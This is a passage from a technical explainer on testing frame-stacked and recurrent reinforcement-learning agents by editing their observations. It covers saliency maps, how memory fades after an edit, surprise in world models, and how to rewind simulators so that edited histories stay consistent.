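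To show which features matter, a second network was trained to produce the masks. It gives every pixel in the stack a weight between 0 and 1, and the agent acts on the weighted stack. Training rewards the second network for keeping the agent's actions and values the same while hiding as many pixels as possible. The data came from 10,000 episodes of 64 steps each. In a driving game, the attention maps highlighted other cars mainly in the two newest frames, and the same car got less weight in older frames. The weights are relative, because a stronger reward for hiding pixels makes the older frames fade from the map even if the agent still uses them.

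As a check, the team trained new policies that saw only the pixels a given method selected. With the team's own maps, the policies scored 2,903 in the driving game Enduro and 2,517 in Seaquest. With maps made by blurring parts of the image, the method of *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, they scored 1,741 and 1,830. These results support using the team's maps to find useful pixels, but they measure what new policies can learn from those pixels, not what the original agent used.

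Shi and colleagues then retrained the mapping network for each masking scheme, again without changing the agent. With place 3 or 4 masked, attention moved to earlier frames, and with both masked, it moved to the two oldest. They take this as evidence that the agent partly recovers motion from what remains. But some of the shift follows from the method, since a map cannot highlight features that the mask has removed. The drop in return is better evidence, but they report it only in graphs, which are better for ranking the schemes than for determining exactly how much each one reduces return.

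Masking also differs from moving a ball because it removes evidence instead of supplying false evidence. An agent that copes well with a missing position may still react strongly to a wrong one.

### Training agents with less history

Another approach is to train separate agents on different amounts of history. This shows how much history an agent needs to learn a game well, but not which frames a trained agent uses. Shi and colleagues trained recurrent agents on one, two, three or four frames, with five runs each. The one-frame agents performed badly despite their memory, and performance improved with each added frame. An agent with four frames and no memory did not do significantly worse than the recurrent one. The one-frame agents' attention maps fell almost entirely on the current frame, which suggests that these agents had not learned to carry motion information in memory.

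In an earlier study, from 2015, Hausknecht and Stone gave their LSTM agent a four-frame stack. They expected the convolutional layers to detect velocity and free the memory for other work, but performance did not improve on the games they examined. The two studies used different training algorithms and memory units, so a tester can't assume that an agent with both a stack and a memory gets motion information from one rather than the other. In 2025, Castro reported that changing the stack length or the frame skip can greatly affect the performance of DQN, which has no memory. That experiment covered five Atari games with five runs per setting.

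Shang and colleagues ran experiments with simulated bodies and no images. They used five control tasks and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous movements. The agents described in the previous section received current positions, with or without position differences. Two more agents received the last four positions without the differences, one as a plain stack and one through an LSTM. Both did significantly worse than the agent with differences on most tasks, over three runs each.

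The plain stack contained the same information, and a single network layer could compute the differences from it, so the gap must come from learning. Having velocity available in a stack does not guarantee that an agent has learned to use it well. A tester therefore has to measure an agent's use of motion instead of assuming it from the input format.

With images, it also matters when a network combines the frames. Shang and colleagues tried late fusion, in which the network encodes each frame separately and then joins the four encodings. Without differences between the encodings, late fusion matched early fusion on a task of swinging up a pendulum but did significantly worse on a four-legged walking task. They suggest that early fusion lets the convolutional layers process motion too, instead of only the later layers. Adding pixel differences to the input helped, though less reliably than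 adding differences between encodings, as their Flare network does. On the pendulum task, Flare did best with two frames and more could make it worse, so an agent may have good reason to ignore the oldest frames in its stack.

Flare's advantage on Atari is less certain. In the original paper it beat Rainbow, a strong DQN variant, on five of eight games, including Breakout (345 against 280), but lost on Seaquest (13,901 against 24,090). In *Temporal Shift Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas, Wongpiromsarn and Jannesari (2021) compared their own version of Flare with plain stacking on four games. Flare was well ahead on Asterix, level on Riverraid, behind on Freeway and far behind on Pong, where its total reward was negative. The change of implementation may explain some of this, but explicit differences between frames don't help in every game.

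### Which frames saliency methods alter

Blurring an image region by region is one way to make a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image affects an agent's output. For a frame-stacked agent, the map is hard to interpret without knowing which frames the method altered.

Huber and colleagues compared five such methods on DQN agents with four-frame stacks. Occlusion covers a small square with one colour, and Noise Sensitivity blurs a circle. RISE multiplies the image by random masks, and LIME blacks out segments of similar pixels. SARFA can use blur or occlusion, but scores the effect on one particular action. The journal version, *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022), defines the input as an 84 × 84 grid of pixels, each with four values, one per frame. Each method alters pixels of this grid, so by these definitions it alters the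 same location in all four frames.

A small perturbation can still change an object in only one frame of the stack. The settings that scored best within the study's time limit included an occlusion patch 2 pixels wide. A patch over pixels 34 and 35 hides a small ball in the second-newest frame but leaves it visible in the other three, producing a mixed stack in which the ball flickers. The corresponding blur has a radius of 3 pixels. When centred on pixel 33, it blurs all four positions of a ball moving horizontally. In both cases, the map has one value per location and cannot show in which frame the location mattered. A tester can recover that information by altering one frame at a time and making a map for each of the four. The recurrent agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* receive only the current frame, so blurring alters just that one.

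The fill colour matters too. Huber and colleagues tested each map by starting from a fully covered image and uncovering pixels, most relevant first. A map scored higher the faster the agent's output recovered. On Pac-Man, maps made with black patches scored 3.08 when the covering was black but 0.54 when it was random noise. Maps made with grey patches scored 0.32 with the black covering and 2.98 with noise, while a random map scored 0.53 and 0.85 respectively. A tester who masks frames should therefore use several fills and trust only effects that appear with all of them.

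### Speeds beyond the training range

None of these experiments measures how a trained agent responds as an object's implied speed rises past what the game allows. Shi and colleagues removed evidence of motion, and Shang and colleagues changed what agents received during training. Such and colleagues added increasingly severe noise to the images and recorded the drop in score, but noise does not correspond to any particular speed.

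A tester could easily build a graded test of speed by keeping the ball at 36 in the newest frame and drawing it at 36 − v, 36 − 2v and 36 − 3v in the older ones, for each speed v. Setting v = 2 gives the original stack, and v = 12 puts the oldest position at the edge of the image. The ball's current position and its lack of acceleration are the same at every speed. If the tester also adjusts the vertical positions to keep the slope of the path constant, the direction of travel stays the same and only the speed varies.

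The tester would then plot the action probabilities against v. The curve might continue smoothly past the fastest ball seen in training, level off, or change abruptly. A smooth continuation would suggest that the agent treats an impossible speed as a very high one, while an abrupt change would suggest that it no longer treats the input as a speed. Without this curve, the tester cannot tell how much of the response to a 22-pixel jump comes from its apparent speed, and has to compare several edited histories to separate the causes.

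### Agents that see a single frame

Some agents receive one image and have no memory, so an edit cannot create a false velocity between frames. The main examples come from Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Each observation is one colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, gave its baseline agents only the current frame. Agents with a four-frame stack performed similarly in most games, with a noticeable difference in a few. *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2023) also used no stacking and found a clear benefit from memory in only one standard Procgen game, the maze chase Chaser.

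Not every Procgen agent works this way, so a tester should still check each agent's input. For instance, *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* stacks 8 or 16 frames.

A single image can also show velocity explicitly. In CoinRun, the platform game described earlier, the player needs to know its velocity to act optimally. In the original version, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), two small squares in the upper left corner of the image show horizontal and vertical velocity. Agents learned fastest with these squares. Frame stacking and recurrent networks gave similar qualitative results but generalized less well to new levels.

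The current version of CoinRun leaves out the velocity squares, which makes the game significantly harder according to the *Procgen Benchmark* documentation. The paint_vel_info setting restores them in some games but is off by default. Two agents trained on "CoinRun" may therefore get velocity from different sources, or one may not get it at all.

Painted velocity makes some edits easier. A tester can change the squares and leave the player where it is, or move a coin without affecting the painted speed. But covering the upper left corner, which looks like empty background, would remove the agent's only direct reading of its own velocity. The squares also show only the player's velocity, not that of an enemy pacing back and forth.

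If an agent does receive a stack of frames in CoinRun, edits to those frames have to account for the moving camera. The image stays centred on the player, so a motionless coin shifts left on the screen as the player runs right. If a tester draws a new coin at the same pixel in every frame, the coin appears to move with the player. To look motionless, it has to shift between frames by the same amount as the ground around it.

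## Testing how an agent with memory responds

An edited image leaves a four-frame stack after four decision steps, but its effect on a recurrent agent's memory fades gradually. How fast it fades depends on the network's learned weights, so the tester can't work it out from the input settings. The memory also reflects where the ball was before the edit, so the edited image conflicts with the memory from the start.

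An LSTM shows where the rate of fading comes from. It updates each number c in its memory as

c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·g

where g is new content computed from the current input. The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and set how much old content the network keeps and how much new content it adds. If f stays at 0.9, a change that the edited image made to c shrinks to 35% of its size after ten steps. If f stays at 0.5, only 0.1% remains. The network recomputes its gates at every step, partly from the current image, so an edited image can also change how fast the memory fades.

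### A worked example of a fading edit

A simple filter of the kind used to track moving objects makes this concrete. It keeps an estimate x of the ball's position and an estimate v of its velocity. At each decision step it predicts where the ball will be, measures the error e against the image, and corrects both estimates:

prediction = x + v

e = observed position − prediction

new x = prediction + 0.5e

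new v = v + 0.1e

The gains of 0.5 and 0.1 are arbitrary, and this illustrative filter does not model any trained agent. Suppose its position and velocity estimates are 34 and 2, so it predicts that the ball will be at 36. A one-off edit shows the ball at 56. The error is 20, and the new estimates are 46 and 4. The filter now predicts 50, but the next image is unedited and shows the ball at 38. The error is −12, and the estimates become 44 and 2.8. The last two columns of the table give the ball's predicted position five decision steps ahead, using x + 5v as before.

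| Decision step | Ball in the image | Prediction | Position estimate | Velocity estimate | Expected in five steps | Same, without the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 36 | 46 | 4 | 66 | 46 |
| 2 | 38 | 50 | 44 | 2.8 | 58 | 48 |
| 3 | 40 | 46.8 | 43.4 | 2.1 | 54 | 50 |
| 4 | 42 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 1.8 | 52.6 | 52 |
| 5 | 44 | 45.5 | 44.8 | 1.6 | 52.8 | 54 |
| 6 | 46 | 46.4 | 46.2 | 1.6 | 54.1 | 56 |

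At step 5 a four-frame stack would hold only genuine images, but the filter's velocity estimate is still about 1.6 instead of 2. It doesn't get within 0.1 of the true value until step 13. The error in the expected position also changes sign, from 20 pixels too far at step 1 to about 2 pixels short at step 6. If a tester averaged the agent's response over ten steps, these errors would partly cancel.

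At step 1, the expected position moves by exactly 20 pixels, as it would after a whole-stack edit. This match is misleading because only 10 of those pixels come from the new position. The other 10 come from the false velocity, and the total would differ with other gains.

A persistent edit takes longer to settle in this filter than a one-off edit, although it produces fewer mixed inputs in a stack. The ball appears at 56, 58, 60 and so on, and the filter closes the gap by raising its velocity estimate, which peaks at 4.9 at step 3. At step 4, when a four-frame stack would be consistent again, the estimate is 4.7. It is still 2.6 when the edited ball reaches the agent's paddle at pixel 74 at step 10, so the filter never has the right velocity while the ball is in flight.

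A trained network may handle the jump differently. It could discard an image that conflicts too strongly with its memory, or discard the memory and start again from the image. The tester has to measure the response at every step, preferably against a copy of the agent that receives the same frames without the edit.

### What blurring a single frame can miss

The blurring method of *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* is one of the best-known tests of recurrent agents. At time t it changes frame t only and leaves all earlier frames as they were. The score for each location is

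S = ½‖u − u′‖²

where u is the vector of outputs from which the network calculates its action probabilities, and u′ is the same vector after the blur. Both runs use the same memory, built from unedited frames. The score therefore measures how much the newest frame adds to what the memory already holds.

In these agents, each 80 × 80 image passes through four convolutional layers and then an LSTM with 256 units. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the ball was approaching, blurring the agent's paddle changed the output, but blurring the ball had hardly any effect. The ball dominated the map only after the winning shot. The paper attributes this to the determinism of the game, in which the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent needs little information from each frame. It concludes that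 the agent had learned a precise series of actions and overfitted to this opponent.

An intact memory could produce the same map even in an agent that follows the ball closely. This is an inference that the paper did not test. If the filter above skipped its correction whenever the ball was hidden, hiding the ball in one frame would leave it with its predicted estimates of 36 and 2, the same as if it had seen the ball. The saliency score would be zero, although every estimate depends on the ball. A blur centred on pixel 36 would also leave the ball's apparent position unchanged, but moving the ball to 56 in that frame would shift the position estimate by 10 pixels.

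A state edit could distinguish between the two explanations. If the tester changes the ball's path in the simulator, an agent that plays a memorized series of actions should miss the ball, while an agent that tracks it should move to meet it. Hiding the ball for a few frames is less useful, because either agent could go that long without seeing it.

The paper checked its method against a known answer. At the top of each frame, it added "hint pixels" that encoded the action an expert would take, and it trained agents to copy the expert. The saliency maps clearly distinguished these agents from a control group trained with random hints. But each hint was new information in the current frame, so the check supports the method for features that the memory can't predict. The position of a ball in flight is more predictable, because earlier frames largely determine it.

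To study the memory directly, the same paper shrank the LSTM's memory vector by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. The pattern was less clear in Space Invaders. The paper calls these results preliminary and says the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at those moments. A tester could check this by disturbing an irrelevant part of the image at the same moments. Shrinking the whole vector also can't show what the memory contains, because it changes everything stored there at once, including position and velocity.

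### Hiding whole frames

Hausknecht and Stone forced agents to rely on memory for longer by blanking the whole screen with probability 0.5 at each decision step. In this "Flickering Pong", their recurrent agent averaged 12.1 points and a DQN agent with a ten-frame stack averaged −9.9, on a scale from −21 to 21. The recurrent agent's training updates also covered ten steps, so both agents learned from the same length of history.

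About 99% of the DQN agent's ten-frame stacks would contain at least two visible images, which is enough in principle to calculate the ball's velocity, so missing information doesn't explain its poor score. But the gap between those images varies from stack to stack, so the network can't rely on one fixed comparison between frames. The recurrent agent did combine images over time. Individual units in its LSTM responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a wall or the agent missing it.

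Recurrence helped in Pong, but Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic benefit from it across ten flickering games. In one of them, Beam Rider, the DQN agent scored 1,686 points against the recurrent agent's 618. In Frostbite, the recurrent agent scored far higher than DQN on complete screens (2,875 against 519) but slightly lower when the screens flickered (414 against 436).

Training agents on complete screens and then testing them on flickering ones is closer to editing a finished agent's input. Across nine games, frame-stacked and recurrent agents both scored much lower with flicker, but the recurrent agents kept a larger share of their original scores at every level of flicker. Training with flicker and testing without it caused no such loss. The agent trained on Flickering Pong improved as more screens became visible and played almost perfectly when it saw them all.

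A network trained with flicker can learn to use its memory when the screen goes blank, while one trained on complete screens may treat the blank as a picture of an empty court. Hiding a feature from an agent trained on complete screens therefore measures both the effect of losing information and the agent's reaction to an unfamiliar image.

### How well world models represent velocity

A memory can pass on a false velocity only if it represents velocity. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) measured whether three world models do. DreamerV3 receives one image per decision step and keeps earlier information in a recurrent state. TD-MPC2 and LeWM normally receive the last three images, so an edit to a single image drops out of their input after three steps, much as it would with a frame stack.

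The three test tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart (CartPole) and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. The researchers froze each trained model's weights and trained a small separate network (a probe) to read the true positions and velocities from the model's latent state. They expressed the probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers, so 100% means no better than the control. In most conditions the error was 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. Velocity error was much higher for models that learned from images than for models that received the true physical state.

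On CartPole, the researchers also trained versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM that received one image instead of three:

| Model | Input | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Three images | 11.45% |
| TD-MPC2 | One image | 130.61% |
| LeWM | Three images | 10.16% |
| LeWM | One image | 130.39% |
| DreamerV3 | One image per step, with recurrent state | 9.51% |

With one image and no memory, the models had no velocity information. Supplying the true velocities alongside the single image reduced the error to 1–2%. DreamerV3's result suggests that its recurrent state works about as well as the three-image window, although the models also differ in other ways. Because the one-image models were trained that way from the start, these results show where the velocity information comes from, but not what happens when a tester removes or falsifies frames after training.

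Velocity errors were also larger when the cart and pole moved fast. An edit that implies an extreme speed may therefore put the latent state in a range where even real velocities are hard to decode, so a tester should trust a decoded position more than a decoded velocity.

Decoding doesn't reveal what the agent will do, either. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 earned high rewards even though their latent predictions diverged from what actually happened within a few steps. On CartPole, TD-MPC2's predictions from images scored 29.6% ten steps ahead, where 100% is a perfect match. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for an inaccurate dynamics model. If so, an edit could visibly distort the latent state and leave the action unchanged. The tasks were simple and deterministic, and they present their results as counterexamples to the idea that good control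 implies an accurate model, not as evidence about all world models.

### Prediction and correction inside a world model

Dreamer agents predict and correct much as the filter does. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, give the equations for DreamerV2. Write h(t) for the encoded history, z(t) for the description of the current moment, x(t) for the image and a(t) for the action. The update has three parts:

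History: h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))

Prediction without the image: p(ẑ(t) | h(t))

Correction with the image: p(z(t) | h(t), x(t))

The agent's full latent state is the pair h(t) and z(t). An impossible image changes z(t) at the step of the edit, but it doesn't change h until the next step because h(t) depends only on earlier steps. At that first step, z(t) takes in the ball at 56, while the prediction still puts it near 36. The agent therefore acts on a state that combines the unedited history with the edited image.

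One step later, the altered z enters the history and changes the prediction. If only one image was edited, the genuine image with the ball at 38 now conflicts with the altered prediction, so a single edit causes at least two mismatches. The filter's errors of 20 and −12 show the same pattern. From then on, z receives only genuine images, but h can still hold information from the edited one.

The filter had to produce a single position, 46, between its prediction and the image. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that a Dreamer agent's prediction and correction are both categorical distributions, meaning sets of probabilities over discrete codes. The agent's corrected state could instead divide its probability between codes for a ball at 36 and codes for a ball at 56. It could also be a combination of codes that never occurred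 in training, which would make the policy's response hard to predict.

Information that enters only through the correction may not carry forward well. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave DreamerV3 true velocities alongside each image, its velocity error fell only from 9.51% to 8.06%, and its predictions did not improve. They suggest this may be partly because the velocities entered the correction but not the prediction.

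### Measuring the conflict between memory and image

Training reduces the difference between the prediction and the correction, so on familiar sequences the two nearly agree. Zollicoffer and colleagues use their Kullback–Leibler divergence as a measure of surprise. To decide how much surprise is too much, they also run the model with an empty history, h₀. They treat an image as normal if

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

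The left side is the surprise. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to its corrected state with the image alone than with neither image nor history. Because the rule compares these two quantities, it needs no hand-picked threshold. With made-up values, an ordinary image might give 0.5 on the left and 6 − 2 = 4 on the right, and so pass, while an impossible image might give 5 on the left and 6 − 3 = 3 on the right, and so fail.

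The same divergences could help a tester see whether the model relied more on the image or on its memory after an edit. The model has mostly followed the image if the corrected state is close to the state computed from the image alone, and has mostly followed its memory if the corrected state is close to the prediction from history alone. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that, in a simple grid world, the model relied mostly on the image early in training and later learned to use its history, so two checkpoints of the same agent might respond differently to the same edit.

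The researchers tested their rule by running trained agents, without retraining, in altered versions of their environments. In the Atari game Freeway the cars became invisible, and in the grid world lava appeared. The screens that the model then reconstructed from its latent state differed radically from the real ones. These changes were permanent, and the researchers exclude one-off sensory errors from their definition of novelty, so their experiments are closer to a persistent edit than to a single altered frame.

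### When objects jump in the middle of an episode

In *LeWorldModel*, which introduced LeWM, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) teleported objects to random positions partway through an episode in three simulated environments: a dot moving between two rooms, a pusher with a T-shaped block, and a robot arm with a cube. For comparison, they changed an object's colour instead. They measured surprise as the difference between the model's prediction of the next image's encoding and the actual encoding.

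Teleportation caused a clear spike in LeWM's surprise in all three environments (p < 0.01), while the increase after a colour change was weaker and not statistically significant. Two other world models, PLDM and DINO-WM, reacted to both changes in the two flat environments. In the three-dimensional cube environment, PLDM's surprise did not rise consistently for either change, and DINO-WM's did not rise significantly. Low surprise therefore doesn't prove that a history is realizable, because a cube can jump across the scene without reliably raising a model's surprise.

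Khan (2026), in *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*, ran a similar test on video from a farm robot. The altered clips contained a sudden change of place, reversed time, a jump in brightness or swapped colours. The reversed clips test temporal consistency most directly, because every image in them is genuine and only the order is wrong. The difference in average surprise between altered and normal clips, combined over all four changes, was 0.067 for a standard LeWM model and 0.120 for a version that also learned from depth images during training. On a separate benchmark, the figures were 0.035 and 0.099.

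Khan's two models have the same architecture after training, and both saw the same edits. Surprise therefore depends on how a model was trained as well as on the edit, so raw surprise scores from two agents aren't comparable.

None of these tests shows how an agent's actions change. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) assumes that a noticeable prediction error means the policy is also in an unfamiliar situation, because DreamerV3's policy and world model learn from the same data. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) makes the same assumption and flags a change when the error in predicted observations or rewards is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. It also tracks rewards because errors in observations alone don't show whether a change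 affects the task. For the same reason, a tester who finds high surprise still has to check whether the action changed.

Some agents choose which inputs to ignore based on how surprising they are. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) trained an agent on six views of Crafter, a survival game, and had it mask views in order of how surprising they were. If a tester edited one view, such an agent might mask it before it affected the policy. The agent's behaviour would then stay the same because the masking worked, even if the edited feature was important.

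### Letting the memory adjust

A mismatch between memory and image also occurs in ordinary training. Many recurrent agents learn from stored stretches of past play that begin in the middle of an episode, so the network needs a starting memory. An empty memory is wrong because the game was already in progress, and a memory saved during play is out of date because the network's weights have changed since.

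Kapturowski et al., in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied this "recurrent state staleness" and derived a better training strategy from their experiments. The resulting agent, R2D2, was the first to exceed human-level performance in 52 of 57 Atari games. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) credits the R2D2 work with showing that stored memories and burn-in can both reduce the problem. In burn-in, the network processes some earlier frames to update its memory before it starts learning from the frames that follow. The 2025 paper's agent uses a context of 160 steps, which plays a similar role.

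Burn-in may matter less for agents with a short memory. Hausknecht and Stone compared updates that carried the memory through a whole episode with updates that started at random points with an empty memory. Performance was similar across a set of games, but they note that starting with an empty memory makes it harder to learn anything that spans more steps than a single update, which covered ten steps in their case.

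All of this evidence comes from training on genuine frames, but the same reasoning applies to edited ones, so a run of consistent frames should gradually replace a memory that doesn't fit them. To find how many frames an agent needs, a tester can start several copies with different memories, such as an empty one and one taken from another game, and show them all the same consistent frames. The burn-in is long enough once the copies' action probabilities agree and stay that way. If the agent also has a frame stack, as in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the tester should start counting only when the stack no longer mixes edited and unedited frames.

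The game may not leave enough time for burn-in. In the filter example, the velocity estimate comes within 0.1 of the true value only at step 15 of the persistent edit, but the edited ball reaches the paddle at step 10. The tester would have to begin the edit earlier in the ball's flight or rebuild the memory from an earlier point in the game. Burn-in can also fail to remove information the network has learned to keep for a long time. If an LSTM holds a forget gate at 0.99, more than a third of an old value remains after 100 steps.

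## Making an edit consistent when the simulator can be rewound

A tester who can save and restore the simulator's state can often avoid giving the agent a false history, rather than waiting for its effects to fade. The tester restores an earlier state, makes the change there, and lets the game draw every frame the agent will see. Editing only the current state is quicker, and the game still draws the current frame correctly, but the agent keeps its record of the unedited game. If the tester moves the ball to 56, the frame stack still contains the old images at 30, 32 and 34, and a recurrent agent's memory still reflects the old game.

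The leftover frames can distort a result even when the edit is reasonable. In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) compared agents that differed only in incidental details of their training, such as the random seed. For each training method, they took 30 states from one agent's play, edited them in Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari-like games, and sampled the actions of ten other agents. They measured agreement as R = 1 − D / log₂(10), where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all ten agents have the same action probabilities. R is 1 if all ten choose "up", and falls to about 0.70 if five of them switch to "down", because D is then 1 bit. Ten agents that agree about a ball at 56 might still react differently to a ball that jumps there from 34, so R measures agreement about the edited state only if the earlier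 frames in the stack are consistent with that state.

### Shifting every frame in the stack

The easiest fix is to apply the same change to every frame in the stack. Researchers do this routinely when they train agents on randomly altered images. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (RAD; Laskin, Lee et al., 2020) uses random cropping as one of its alterations and applies the same crop to all frames in a stack.

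Suppose the crop removes 5 pixels from the left of every frame. The ball then appears at 25, 27, 29 and 31 and still moves 2 pixels per decision step. If the four frames instead lost 5, 11, 2 and 8 pixels, the ball would appear at 25, 21, 32 and 28, with velocities of −4, 11 and −4. The motionless walls would also seem to jump by 6 or 9 pixels.

Applying the same crop to every frame moves the whole picture, so it also preserves the distances between objects. Shifting only the ball changes its distance from other objects, so it can appear to bounce in empty space. A stationary object such as a coin has no velocity to preserve, so making the same change in every frame is usually enough. This fails if the agent has just walked through the coin's new position without collecting it.

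With a simulator, the tester can combine this repair with a state edit by setting the ball to 56 in the game and shifting it by 20 pixels in the three older images. The agent then sees the ball at 50, 52, 54 and 56, and the game continues to 58. The tester still has to redraw the three older images by hand and write them into the stack's buffer.

### Waiting for the old frames to leave

The tester can also edit the state, let the game run, and measure the response only when the stack holds no frames from before the edit. With four frames, that is the fourth decision step. To have the ball at 56 by then, the tester makes the edit three steps early, when the ball would have been at 30, and puts it at 50:

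| Decision step | Positions in the stack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24, 26, 28, 50 |
| 2 | 26, 28, 50, 52 |
| 3 | 28, 50, 52, 54 |
| 4 | 50, 52, 54, 56 |

The game draws every image, so the tester doesn't have to redraw any. But the agent chooses three actions while the ball appears to have jumped. If it jerks its paddle in response, the paddle is in the wrong place by step 4, and the tester measures the response to a different state. The tester can prevent this by choosing those three actions for the agent, but then has to decide what they should be.

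Waiting also fails if the edits come too often. Atrey and colleagues tested whether an agent used the score shown in Amidar, in one case by resetting the score to zero every 5 to 20 steps. In a four-frame stack, each reset produces three stacks that show both the old score and the new one. Mixed stacks would then account for 15% of the agent's decisions at the longest interval and 60% at the shortest. For a recurrent agent, there is no fixed number of steps to wait.

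### Rewinding and replaying

Rewinding and replaying the game avoids stacks that mix edited and unedited frames. The tester restores an earlier state, edits it, and repeats the recorded actions so that the game draws a new set of frames.

At decision step t, the stack holds the images from steps t − 3 to t, so the edit must be in place before the game draws the oldest of them. Going back m − 1 = 3 steps is just too late for an agent whose images combine two raw frames, because the game has already drawn both raw frames for step t − 3. Testers normally save the state between decision steps, so in practice they need to go back m = 4 steps:

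```
restore the state saved at step t − m, with its random generator
edit the state (position and velocity)
for k = t − m, ..., t − 1:
    send recorded action a(k) through the usual preprocessing
    add the resulting image to the stack
    check the ball, score and lives
give the stack to the agent and record its output
```

At step t − 4 in the running example, the ball is at 28. The tester moves it to 48, and the replay produces images with the ball at 50, 52, 54 and 56. Gymnasium's preprocessing also gives the edit two raw frames to take effect before the game draws the pair that the agent sees.

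The tester doesn't need access to the stack's buffer, because four new images replace the four old ones. But preprocessing code may keep its own records, such as the number of lives left, and restoring the emulator doesn't rewind those. The tester should therefore run the whole procedure once without an edit. If this run doesn't reproduce the original stack pixel for pixel, something is missing from the saved state or the replay.

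How far a tester needs to rewind depends on how many frames the agent's input covers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) compared Atari agents that received the last four images with agents that received a list of object properties from the last two frames. A tester would need to regenerate only two frames for the agents that received object properties.

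### When a shifted ball would have been inside a wall

A replay can produce histories that no shift of the old frames can. Suppose the ball in the running example also moves vertically, away from the top wall at 3 pixels per step. The tester wants it 8 pixels closer to the wall at step t, still moving away at the same speed. The table gives its distance from the wall:

| History | t − 4 | t − 3 | t − 2 | t − 1 | t |
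|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Every frame shifted by 8 | −5 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Replayed from a new state | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Shifting every frame to put the ball 7 pixels from the wall and moving away gives a plausible current frame, but it puts the ball inside the wall at step t − 3, the oldest image in the stack. A real ball would have just bounced off the wall. To produce that history, the tester sets the ball 5 pixels from the wall at step t − 4 and reverses its vertical velocity so that it moves towards the wall. The ball moves 3 pixels in the first step, reaches the wall and comes back 1 pixel in the second, then moves away.

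The final position and velocity are what the tester wanted, but the agent sees a bounce that was not in the original stack. No replay can avoid this, because a ball in free flight can't reach that position at that velocity without the bounce. If the bounce could affect the agent, the tester should choose a smaller shift, such as 2 pixels, which gives distances of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13.

### Setting position and velocity together

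The wall example required two changes because simulators store position and velocity separately. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues create a Pong variant with a frozen opponent by reading the ball's horizontal speed from one memory cell and overwriting the opponent's vertical position in another. Changing a ball's position cell moves the ball without changing its speed, which is what the tester wants for a simple shift. To reverse the ball, the tester has to change the speed cell as well.

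The same applies to MuJoCo, a physics engine for simulating robots and walking bodies, which stores positions in an array called qpos and velocities in one called qvel. If a tester moves an object by writing a new position at every step but leaves qvel at zero, the images show a moving object that the engine treats as stationary. An agent that also receives velocity readings would get readings that contradict the images, and the object would stop as soon as the tester stopped moving it.

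In Atari games, finding the right memory cells takes some work. *OCAtari* notes that values in memory are at best correlated with what appears on the screen. In Kangaroo, for instance, the player's position depends on several values. So a tester should write the new values, advance the game, and check where the object appears.

### Recorded actions or new ones

During a replay, the tester can send the recorded actions or let the agent choose again from the edited frames. Suppose the agent moved its paddle up by 2 pixels in each of the four steps because the original ball was heading there. With the recorded actions, the paddle ends in the same place and only the ball differs. But if the ball had been 20 pixels closer, the agent might have kept its paddle still, so the replay may contain actions the agent would not have chosen.

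If the agent chooses its actions again after the rewind, the actions leading up to step t are its own, but the paddle ends 8 pixels lower than in the recording. A different action at step t could then be a response to the ball, the paddle's position or both.

Recorded actions are better for testing whether the ball's position affects this particular decision with the rest of the scene unchanged, while new actions are better for showing what the agent would have done if the ball had been 20 pixels further right from step t − 4. Running both over four steps takes little compute, and if they give the same answer, the choice between them doesn't matter.

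The tester can check how unnatural the recorded actions are by logging the probability that the agent gives each one during the edited replay. If these are 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, their product is about 0.3, so the agent would have chosen the same four actions about 30% of the time. If the product is far smaller than for the unedited frames, the agent is seeing a past that it would rarely have produced. The problem grows with the length of the replay. Over four steps the paddle may end up slightly out of place, but over forty it may miss the ball and lose the point.

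Some experiments deliberately test an agent from a history that another agent produced. Avery and colleagues took states from an eleventh agent so that they could compare the other ten in identical situations. If each agent had played its own way to the test, the agents would have reached different states, making their actions hard to compare.

### What a counterfactual holds fixed

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a way to work out what would have happened if one thing had been different. It has three steps:

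1. Infer the noise, meaning the random events that must have occurred to produce the actual outcome.
2. Intervene by changing the variable of interest.
3. Predict the new outcome with the same noise.

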